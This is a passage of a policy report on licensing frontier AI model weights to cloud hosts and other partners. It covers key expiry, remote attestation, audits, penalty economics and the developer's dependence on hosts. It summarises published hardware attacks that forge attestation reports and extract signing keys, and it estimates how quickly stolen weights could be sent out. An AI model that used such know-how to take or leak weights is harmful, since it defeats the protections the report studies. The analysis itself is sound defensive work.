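Under the draft, partners at SL2 could assess themselves, subject to occasional inspections. Partners at SL3 and above would need an outside assessment every year, as the US rule required, and another after any major change to the site. Assessors at SL4 would need experience defending against intelligence agencies, which RAND expects of those who test security at that level. Meeting the US rule's main standard would not be enough for SL4, because RAND lists it as one of dozens of requirements for that level.

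A contract can provide only some of what makes such a scheme work. In a study of how industries such as nuclear power and health care enforce security standards, RAND identified four elements: capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. A developer can write the requirements itself. But it would struggle to create a body of experienced assessors who don't depend on it for work, so a government or industry association might have to accredit them.

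After certification, the developer would deliver the encrypted weights and release the keys separately. Each key would work on one machine for seven days, much as a cinema's key works in one media block for the dates of a booking. The machine would get its next key only if it was on the approved list, belonged to a site with a current certificate, and supplied evidence that it was running approved software. Under two conditions taken from the EU code, the partner would also have to store keys in a dedicated security chip and decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

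The expiry date is useful only if the machine has a reliable clock. Microsoft's SL3000 rules include a suitable clause, which forbids a secure clock from reporting a valid time after someone resets it. Another SL3000 rule would be harmful here because it requires a device to recover all its old keys after a key change, so that films already stored on it keep playing. A partner's machine should instead destroy old keys, so that the developer can make a stored model unusable if necessary.

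Companies can already buy something similar for less valuable models. Irdeto's *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* advertises software that ties a model to particular processors and limits how long a customer can use it. Irdeto, which also tests Widevine devices, aims the product at models in cars, games and medical equipment. The product shows there is a market for DRM-style controls on models, but an advertisement is poor evidence that they would stop a determined expert.

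### Reports, updates and termination

Under the EU code, a developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that someone has taken a model's weights, then update it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A partner that kept a theft quiet, as Larson Studios did with the stolen Netflix episodes, could therefore delay the first report for months.

The draft would give a partner 24 hours to tell the developer about a suspected theft, whether or not it had proof. A first report could be a single sentence. The partner would then have to preserve its logs and let the developer's investigators in. It would also have to report failures that had not led to a theft, such as a copy of the weights found on an unlisted machine, since the reports might help other partners spot similar problems.

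Changes to the rules would apply to weights already delivered. HDCP exempts devices that have already shipped, but a partner would need no such exemption because it can update its servers. The partner would have to install urgent security fixes within days, and the developer would refuse keys to any machine that reverted to an older, weaker version of the software.

When the licence ended, the developer would stop issuing keys, and the last ones would expire within a week. The partner would delete every copy on the registry, including backups and modified versions, while an outside assessor watched. The partner would keep its logs for five years, the period for which the US rule required data centres to keep records, because a stolen copy might take years to surface. A copy that the partner hadn't listed could survive these steps if the developer and the assessor didn't know about it.

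### Three partners and three models

Suppose a developer has three models. Model A is slightly better than the best models anyone can download, and holding it requires SL2. Model B can help a trained person find serious software flaws, and requires SL3. Model C can break into well-protected networks by itself, and requires SL4.

The developer also has three partners. The first is a large cloud company with one special site at SL4 and many ordinary sites at SL3. The second is a foreign government's national data centre at SL3. The third is a manufacturer with a server in its own building at SL2.

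| Partner's site | Level | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, special site | SL4 | May hold | May hold | May hold |
| Cloud company, ordinary sites | SL3 | May hold | May hold | Remote access |
| National data centre | SL3 | May hold | May hold | Remote access |
| Manufacturer's own server | SL2 | May hold | Remote access | Remote access |

The manufacturer's engineers can use Model C, but their requests go to the cloud company's special site, which sends back only the answers. The developer might limit which customers can use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but it would judge customers on their trustworthiness rather than on how well they secure a building.

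The national data centre is harder to grade. SL3 describes how well it resists criminals and its own staff, but the developer may also worry about the government that runs it. RAND mostly assumes that a state stealing weights is foreign, and it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically. Stronger security will not stop a government that runs the centre, so the developer has to decide whether it trusts that government with Model B before it considers the centre's security level. The US rule was right to treat nationality as relevant, even if it relied on nationality too heavily.

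Six months after delivery, a new evaluation finds that Model B can also break into well-protected networks if it has enough computing power to work for longer. A rating could realistically change this way. AISI has found that standard tests limit how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the capability they measure. The EU code treats such an increase as a reason to update a model's risk report.

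Model B now requires SL4. The developer tells every partner the same day and stops delivering the model to SL3 sites. The cloud company starts routing Model B requests to its special site. The national data centre can't reach SL4 in a week, since RAND expects that level may require changes to a data centre's setup. Its keys for Model B expire within seven days, after which it runs Model A locally and uses Model B remotely. Nothing changes for the manufacturer, which never held Model B.

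The cloud company's special site may not have room for all the new traffic. Some customers would then wait longer or lose access, and the developer would lose revenue. That would give the developer a commercial reason to interpret the evaluation generously, just as streaming services have reasons to tolerate outdated devices. The draft would let a named public body, such as AISI in Britain, require a review of a model's rating even if the developer objected.

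Raising the requirement also can't protect a copy already taken. If a spy copied Model B from the national data centre in its third month, when everyone thought SL3 was enough, the new rating would come three months too late. The developer should therefore grade a model by what it might be able to do by the end of the licence, with better tools and more computing power. The EU code requires a similar safety margin when a developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. Graded this way, Model B might have required SL4 from the start, and the national data centre could reasonably have complained that the developer was withholding a model because of a guess.

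Requirements can also fall. Once a downloadable model matched Model A on every dangerous skill, the manufacturer could store Model A without special protection.

### What replaces standard definition?

A viewer whose cheap phone doesn't qualify for high-definition video needs a lower-resolution version. A partner that doesn't qualify for a model's weights also needs a substitute, or it will press the developer to relax the rules.

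The developer could offer a smaller model from the same family. This is the closest equivalent to standard-definition video, because the partner can still run it on its own machines. But size is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to make small models do what only large ones once could. The smaller model would need its own evaluation and might require the same security as the larger one.

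An older model is easier to judge because more people have tested it. AISI found in 2026 that leading downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A year-old closed model may therefore add little to what criminals can already get for free, at least in hacking. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps in capability, so the developer would have to compare the actual models rather than rely on their ages.

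Licensing an older model is safer when partners can already download something equally good, but they then have little reason to sign a licence, accept inspections and pay. The best candidates are models that are better than free ones at useful work, such as translation or accounting, but no better at hacking or weapons design.

A developer might try to produce such a model by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this on downloadable protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective but might not survive further training. A thief with the weights can do that training.

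Remote access lets the partner use the strongest model without receiving its weights. It also lets the developer monitor use and stop access immediately. For a manufacturer that mainly wants good answers, it is probably the best substitute for holding the weights. But many organisations ask for weights because they don't want to send their data to anyone else. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, notes that running a model locally can matter for confidentiality in health care and finance, although it makes misuse harder to monitor.

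Remote access also requires a connection, so a ministry that has to keep working through a cable cut or a diplomatic dispute would want a model on its own machines. The draft would let it keep Model A there for emergencies and its most confidential files, and send the rest of its work to Model C while it is connected.

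## Could a developer verify what a partner does with the weights?

Under the draft licence, a partner's machine gets a new key each week only if it supplies evidence that it is running approved software. The developer can't see the machine, which is in a building the partner owns, so it relies on a signed message. If the developer accepts the message, it sends a key that unlocks the whole model.

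### How a server earns a key

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes one way to arrange this, using confidential computing and remote attestation. The paper presents a design and does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude.

Suppose the national data centre from the draft wants to run Model B. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file, which the data centre can keep in ordinary storage. A thief who copies the file can't use it yet, but could keep it for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Encryption also doesn't prove that nobody has copied the file.

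A server starts a protected virtual machine containing a program that loads and runs the model. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this software as it starts, and signs the result. The developer can compare the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. A match shows that the approved program started, but not that the program is safe. The fingerprint will still match if the program has a flaw that lets an outsider read its memory.

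The developer therefore has to read the program's source code and make sure that the data centre is running that code and nothing else. One way to do this is for both organisations to build the program from the same source and check that the results are identical. The data centre benefits from this check too, because the program handles its staff's questions and it will want to know that the program doesn't send those questions to the developer.

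The server's accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, must also report their state. With NVIDIA's chips, the developer checks the processor's and accelerator's reports together, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The accelerator releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain of evidence passes verification.

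It is less clear how well the accelerator's own memory protects the weights. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026), however, states that chips of both generations hold the weights in readable form and only control who may read them. NVIDIA's technology is proprietary, and the research for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) involved intercepting traffic between its components to work out how it starts up. A developer may therefore have to ask NVIDIA how the memory is protected.

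To request the key, the program then creates a temporary key pair, puts the public key in the signed report and sends the report to the key server. The server checks the signature and the fingerprint, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and sends back the encrypted key. The data centre's other software carries these messages but can't read the weights' key.

If the report is genuine, the key has gone to the approved program, but the developer still doesn't know where that program is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's report while diverting the user's data to a compromised machine. The research concerned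 users' connections to servers, not the release of weights, but a developer would have the same reason to check which machine it is dealing with.

Finally, the program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that such a program also add a fingerprint of the loaded weights to its report. The developer could then tell whether the partner had substituted a retrained version, but not whether another copy of the original was running elsewhere. The report also would not reveal leaks through side channels, such as patterns of memory use that the host can observe from outside. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *TDXRay* that most deployments leave side channels out of their threat model.

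### Where the developer keeps the key

The easiest place to keep the key is the host's key service. A developer that runs its model on Amazon's machines, for example, could use Amazon's service, which can already check Amazon's attestation reports. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host would then have access to both the encrypted weights and the system that can decrypt them. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the rules for releasing the key and request it directly.

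A developer can avoid giving the host that control by running its own key server, but it then has to build the server securely and check the reports correctly. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires a key that never leaves the trusted execution environment. This is hard to combine with the draft's weekly keys, because the developer would have no key to withhold. The approved program could instead keep the key in protected memory and erase it unless the developer sends a signed renewal every seven days.

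The developer must also keep its list of approved programs short. If it replaces a flawed version but leaves the old version's fingerprint on the list, an attacker can start the old version and ask for the key. Widevine had the same problem when streaming services kept accepting outdated browser modules. A developer with a few dozen partners could remove an old version from the list as soon as the last partner had updated.

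### Designs and working systems

Google already sells something close to this. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the connected version of its on-premises Gemini service is meant to protect both the weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use. The customer buys a server with an exact specification, including eight NVIDIA accelerators, and gives Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then installs the software on site.

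The server must then stay in contact with Google so that attestation can continue. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines running the model shut down until contact resumes. This limit is much stricter than the draft's seven-day keys and would not suit a ministry that needs the model during a cable cut. The only model Google Cloud lists for this product is Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a customer who defeated the protections would get weights well behind Google's best.

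In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for a customer's phone, to machines it rents from Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For any component that could leak users' data, Apple requires evidence that traces back to at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised one vendor would still lack the other's signature. NVIDIA reports that its accelerators are now used in the expanded system. Apple built these checks to protect its users' requests, but a developer could keep the same kind of ledger for servers that hold its weights.

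Other companies can rent some of the same technology. In June 2026 Google made NVIDIA's H100 accelerators generally available in Confidential Space, its service for joint work on confidential data. Lugani and Narjala (2026) also announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers could have Intel check a machine's attestation before the machine received any keys. A developer using that option would not have to rely on Google to inspect Google's own machines.

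The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, is the closest thing to a standard licence condition, but it is still at an early stage. It attaches the release conditions to the model, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains how it would work on a customer's machines. A changed fingerprint or an expired authorisation should block the release. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

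### What a visitor with a circuit board could do

All these systems depend on the signing key inside the processor staying secret. In 2025 three research projects showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the key's protections. Each project placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, attributes the Battering RAM attack to KU Leuven and Birmingham, and the WireTap attack to Georgia Tech and Purdue. Battering RAM tampered with protected memory using equipment that cost less than $50. WireTap recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reported that it cost about $1,000. Both attacks worked on an older type of memory.

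The third project, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), did the same to the newer memory in current servers, again for under $1,000. An earlier estimate put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. The team took a signing key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could then use it to sign any report they liked. They ran programs with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by using a report from a different computer.

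In the earlier SGX.Fail research, the vulnerable machine reported that it was outdated, and CyberLink chose to serve it anyway. But even a key server that followed every step correctly could not have detected the TEE.fail forgery from the report alone.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that, for the same reason, the company plans no mitigation. Their position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank mainly fears hackers and other customers, and the cloud company's guards keep both away from the hardware.

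A developer licensing weights may worry about the partner itself, whether a cloud company or a ministry, and the partner employs the guards. Google's on-premises server, for example, uses Intel processors of a generation that TEE.fail covered, and the customer has the physical access that the attack requires. TEE.fail did not test Google's product, however, so it doesn't show that a customer could take Gemini's weights.

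Intel has indicated that it can't fix current processors with an update. A follow-up paper, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026), describes a more serious attack that uses an interposer built from $159 of parts. Installing it takes one brief visit, after which the attacker needs only software. On Intel's system, the attacker could make their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. *DDRop* lists rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access among the ways to reach the hardware. A government that owns the data centre could reach it without compelling anyone else.

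The draft's list of approved machines would stop a stranger who buys a similar server and extracts its signing key at home, but not the partner, whose servers are all on the list.

On this evidence, ordinary servers with confidential computing would not be enough to stop the spying technician described in the draft's SL4 requirements. A partner would also need physical protections, such as a cage that, like a cinema's media block, erases the keys when someone opens it.

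### Checking the building

An auditor can check many things that attestation can't, such as whether server repairs require two people to be present. But audits cover a fixed period and rely on samples and records. The audit report that Apple (2026) published on its system for provisioning Private Cloud Compute covers the year to 30 April 2026 and offers "reasonable assurance" about the company's controls. Three other companies supply physical security at the data centres, so a developer auditing a partner may also have to audit the companies that secure the partner's data centres.

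An audit can support a contract. Amazon, for example, promises in its service terms for Nitro servers that operators have no access to customers' data, and NCC Group has reviewed the servers' design. If the promise turned out to be false, a customer could point to the written term. But a design review can't establish that nobody has modified a particular server since.

Penetration tests are more useful for finding mistakes in a partner's security than for judging the partner's intentions. If the draft's four specialists fail to break in, a similar team of outsiders would probably struggle too. The result reveals much less about a partner whose own managers want the weights, because they can order the guards to let someone in. In some tests, the specialists should therefore be given a technician's badge and try to take a server, to find out how far they get before anyone stops them.

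The developer could also station its own inspectors at the site to watch repairs and check the seals on server cages. Covering one post round the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so one post at each of thirty sites would take 150. The developer could afford this at a handful of SL4 sites, but not at every building where a large cloud company runs a model. Hosts might also object. Amazon holds weights for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither developer would want the other's employees near the servers that hold its weights. Hosts would accept a neutral inspector more easily, though a spy agency could bribe inspectors too.

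The larger the model, the longer a limit on outbound traffic would delay a thief. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and a server that sends 50 kilobytes of answers a second is limited to 100 kilobytes a second. A thief using the whole allowance would need almost four months to send out the weights.

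The limit is much less useful for a large host, because a thief who controlled a thousand such servers could send a different piece of the model from each and finish in under three hours. The developer would also need to monitor total traffic and investigate a sudden rise within minutes.

A partner that controlled the limit on outbound traffic could raise it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a reference design for running one company's model on another's machines, leaves that control with the customer that owns the data. The developer could instead put the limit inside the approved program, where any change would alter the program's fingerprint, or in its own sealed device. Neither option would catch someone who read the weights from memory and carried them out on a drive.

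### A few partners instead of millions of devices

A developer with thirty partners can record every server before sending any weights, make surprise visits, and question the engineers, whereas a streaming service can't visit a customer's home or ask who has opened the television. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the WireTap researchers similarly recommended "not allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes" in networks that let strangers join by presenting an attestation report.

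| Question | Evidence the developer could get | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server running approved software? | A signed report from the processor and accelerators | That nobody has extracted a signing key |
| Which model is loaded? | A fingerprint of the weights in the same report | That the report is genuine |
| Is the server on the approved list? | The processor's identity | That it is still in the approved room and nobody has tampered with it |
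| Who has entered the server room? | Door logs, cameras and resident inspectors | That the logs are complete and the inspectors honest |
| How much data has left? | Traffic counts from the approved program | That nobody took the weights by another route |
| Does a second copy exist? | None, unless the copy surfaces | The partner's word |

The developer can check much less if the partner retrains the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to running a finished model. Engineers who retrain a model change their software often, and each change produces a new fingerprint that the developer would have to approve. A developer that approved every version without reading it would learn only that the partner was running the version it had last submitted.

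The last row of the table is the hardest to improve. A partner can prove that it has a model on a certain server, but not that it has no other copies. The developer could give each partner a slightly different version of the weights, much as a cinema's media block marks each showing, and trace a copy that appeared online. But if an intelligence agency kept its copy on a private network, investigators would have no copy to examine.

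## Would penalties make a partner comply?

Suppose a licence requires two guards outside a server room day and night, and the company that runs the data centre posts only one. It saves the second guard's wages but risks a penalty if the developer finds out. A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever

saving > chance of detection × penalty.

Digital Content Protection caps the damages for breaking HDCP's security rules at $8 million. If a breach has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the expected penalty is $800,000 a year, and a breach that saves more than that is profitable. If covering a post takes five people who each cost $100,000 a year, a company that left two posts empty would save $1 million a year and come out $200,000 ahead on average.

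The developer could prevent this by raising the penalty above $10 million or the chance of detection above 12.5%, which might take only a few more surprise visits. But if the company stood to save $20 million, a penalty capped at $8 million would not deter it even if the developer caught every breach.

The penalty also has to apply when a partner fails to post a required guard, not only when weights are stolen. Suppose a weakly guarded site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the developer could trace half of such thefts to the right partner. An $8 million penalty for a traced theft would then cost the partner an expected $40,000 a year, less than one guard's wages.

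### Eight million dollars in proportion

Hosts publish little about what they spend on protecting weights, but the highest levels of security would be expensive. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS. A partner whose data center is already built may therefore save the most by skimping on security.

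Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that this averages about $11 billion a year. If protecting the weights cost Amazon 1% of that, or $110 million a year, leaving out one hundredth of the protection would save it $1.1 million a year.

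The cap is also small compared with the cost of the model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The $8 million cap would be 1.6% of the cost of a $500 million model. The newest models may cost more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, though that covers far more than one training run.

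Training cost is only a rough guide to the harm from a theft. The developer keeps its own copy but loses its lead over whoever has the stolen one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves also lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that developers have to release models safely. If thieves used the model to attack a hospital, the damages a partner owed under its contract would probably not include the hospital's losses.

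A developer could write a much larger sum into the licence. American courts usually refuse to enforce a fixed sum far above any loss the parties could reasonably have expected, but the likely loss from a stolen frontier model could justify a very large one. A $500 million charge would be harder to defend for a lesser breach, such as leaving a guard post empty.

Developers pay their cloud hosts, so they could also deduct money from the next bill, whereas a film licensor has to collect damages from a device maker. If a contract allowed a 1% deduction from Amazon's average monthly fees while a required control was missing, Amazon would lose about $9 million a month.

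One of Anthropic's own contracts makes a breach more expensive as the sums grow. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. The extra four percentage points come to about $40 million a year on $1 billion of notes.

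### Ten partners over five years

Even a partner that follows every rule may lose the weights, and each new partner adds to the risk. Suppose a developer has ten partners, each with an independent 1% chance of a leak every year. Over five years, that makes 50 partner-years, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Number of partners | 0.2% yearly chance each | 1% yearly chance each | 5% yearly chance each |
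|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% | Over 99% |

Ten partners is a plausible number for a large developer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but it counts Google's investment and cloud contract separately, and some of the other companies probably hold no weights.

One bad partner can add more risk than several good ones combined. If nine partners each have a 0.2% yearly risk of a leak and the tenth has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 29%. Removing the tenth partner lowers that to about 9%, while removing three of the good partners instead lowers it only to about 27%. This is a strong argument for grading, because a developer reduces its risk much more by keeping its best model away from the weakest site than by limiting the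 number of partners.

The 1% figure is an illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence of a low risk. If ten hosts each held weights for four years with a 7% annual risk of theft, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them had a theft. A spy agency that stole weights would also keep the theft secret.

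It is also doubtful that the partners' risks are independent, because many partners would use the same processors and all of them would run software the developer had approved. If the only danger were a single shared flaw, with a 1% chance of someone exploiting it each year, the chance of a leak in five years would be about 5%, but all ten partners might be exposed at once. More realistically, partners would face the shared flaw in addition to their own risks, which raises the five-year chance of a leak from 39% to about 42%.

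An intelligence agency that wants a particular model will probably target the host with the weakest security, so a tenth well-protected site might barely increase the risk of theft by that agency, while a careless one could increase it a lot.

### Depending on the company you police

Digital Content Protection could refuse a license to a small television maker because the lost fee would hardly matter. Anthropic would find it much harder to refuse its largest hosts because it needs them for computing power, sales and investment.

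Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 sets out how much it must pay three of them, whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Host | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

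Cloud providers also handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). The share was 11% in 2023. If it was also 48% in the third quarter alone, when revenue was $17 billion, cloud providers handled nearly $90 million a day.

Some of the same companies finance Anthropic. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published agreement. If Anthropic lost sales by stopping Google from running Anthropic's best model, it might miss a target and lose some of that money.

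These partners have limited formal power over Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners, so they can't use those shares to vote out a director who insists on strict security. But they can still put pressure on Anthropic because it relies on their machines. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing power, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026).

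If an inspector found a serious fault at Amazon, suspending the model would upset customers and reduce Anthropic's revenue, while the minimum payments would continue unless the contract made an exception. Anthropic would be tempted to give Amazon another month to fix the fault. Microsoft took about two years to revoke a compromised CANAL+ certificate, even though it didn't depend on CANAL+ for computing power or half its sales.

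Anthropic's one potentially powerful threat is to end a cloud contract. It can end any of the three if the host commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). If poor protection of the weights counts as a material breach, Amazon could lose an average of $11 billion a year, more than a thousand times the HDCP cap. Outsiders can't tell whether it counts as one, because the exhibits Rijo describes include no hosting contract. Amazon might also doubt the threat, because Anthropic would have to replace the computing power.

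OpenAI may be in a similar position. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion of commitments to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure, and the cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are not publicly known. Developers probably have more power over smaller hosts, which would find it harder to replace such a large customer.

### What large partners stand to lose

Large cloud companies have reasons to protect weights even without a penalty clause. Customers trust them with bank records and government files, and a publicised theft could drive some customers away. Anthropic is also a very valuable customer. Its $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the future business Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September.

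A partner that invests in the developer also bears some of the developer's losses. McEachran reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it went public. If a leak reduced the lower figure by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion. An investor with 12%, the limit on Amazon's stake, would lose $1.8 billion. The HDCP cap would be a minor expense for such an investor.

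Some hosts, such as Google, have their own models to protect, and the same guards, software and engineers could protect a developer's model. The developer could require the host to protect the developer's weights at least as well as those of the host's own best model. The developer would still need to check that the host does so, since the host might keep its own model in a more secure building.

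These incentives are probably stronger than any penalty a developer could negotiate with a large host. But a failure harms a host's reputation only if it becomes public, which gives the host a reason to keep quiet about a theft, as Larson Studios did. A host that competes with the developer might also lose less from a leak than the developer would. Companies with excellent reputations can still have inadequate defences, and IAPS doubts that AI data centres are on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

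A foreign ministry that holds weights has no share price, and taxpayers would pay any fine. Its officials would probably care more about losing the model than about a fine, so suspending access would be a better penalty, provided the ministry couldn't keep running its copy.

### Who else could enforce the rules?

An insurer could make a host's premium depend on regular inspections and refuse to cover a site that failed. Unlike a developer, the insurer wouldn't need the host's computing power. But with no confirmed thefts to study, it would struggle to set a price, and a flaw in a widely used processor could bring claims from every host at once. The insurer would probably cap its payouts, so its incentive to inspect would be much weaker than the possible harm to the public warrants.

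Anthropic's customers can put pressure on the company because many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. But customers have less reason to worry about the weights than about their own data. A bank may never notice that a foreign government has copied the model it uses. Government departments could apply more pressure by buying AI services only from hosts that meet a certain security level.

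Rival developers that share a host could strengthen enforcement, because a fault that one discovers may also threaten the other. A weight licence could let each developer seek a court order against the host, as eligible film companies can against a manufacturer of video players. The host would find it harder to persuade two customers to overlook a fault than one.

Regulators could act even if the developer preferred to wait. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect weights, and making those protections stricter as risks rise. It also proposes audits of the largest data centres and possible sanctions for breaking the rules on training runs. A regulator could extend those sanctions to hosts that protect weights badly.

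NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, examines gaps in AI data-centre security and makes basic recommendations. Insurers and courts could use a final version as a minimum standard. But recommendations alone carry no penalties, and a regulator would need experts who could recognise a poorly secured data centre.

The public has the most to lose and the least power under a private licence. If criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital, a patient who sued the host would have to show that the host had been careless, that the criminals had used the host's copy, and that the model had made the attack possible. The evidence for this might be in confidential logs.

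The licence could partly solve this by giving a public body the right to see inspection reports and ask a court to enforce the security rules. The body should be able to act before a theft, since compensation afterwards wouldn't get the weights back. Public enforcement would also reduce the developer's bargaining problem, because a host couldn't make the public body back down by threatening the developer's supply of chips.

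### One licence for several developers

Developers would have more power over hosts if they all used the same terms. At present, a cloud company that disliked Anthropic's rules could point to a looser contract with OpenAI. With a common licence, each site would also need only one assessment.

But an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law, and a rejected host might accuse the developers of conspiring to exclude it. Constantine Cannon, HDMI LA's law firm, acknowledges that unhappy licensees often make such claims against joint licensing programmes. It says careful design can keep a joint programme lawful, and compares the task to licensing a pool of patents.

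HDMI LA's recent antitrust victory over Availink somewhat supports that view. Ritti suggested in *US court draws hard line between harm to licensing market, antitrust injury* (January 2026) that the ruling could help other licensing bodies facing similar claims. HDMI LA offers its licence on non-discriminatory terms, which makes it look less like an exclusive group.

A common licence for weights would be riskier than HDMI LA's, which sells permission to use one technology, because the developers would be competitors jointly setting conditions for the companies that sell them computing power. If the developers also agreed on how much to pay those companies or when to release models, the security rules would not be a good justification.

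AI developers would be safer copying the film studios' arrangement for cinemas, in which the studios share a specification but make decisions separately. They could share a security standard and assessors, then negotiate prices and penalties and choose hosts individually. They would lose some bargaining power, because a host could still look for the most lenient developer.

Google would also be on both sides of the agreement, as a developer that wants to protect its models and a host that wants to sell computing power. It might favour rules that only the largest cloud companies could afford to meet. An independent body should therefore write the standard, explain why each expensive requirement is necessary, and let smaller hosts challenge it.
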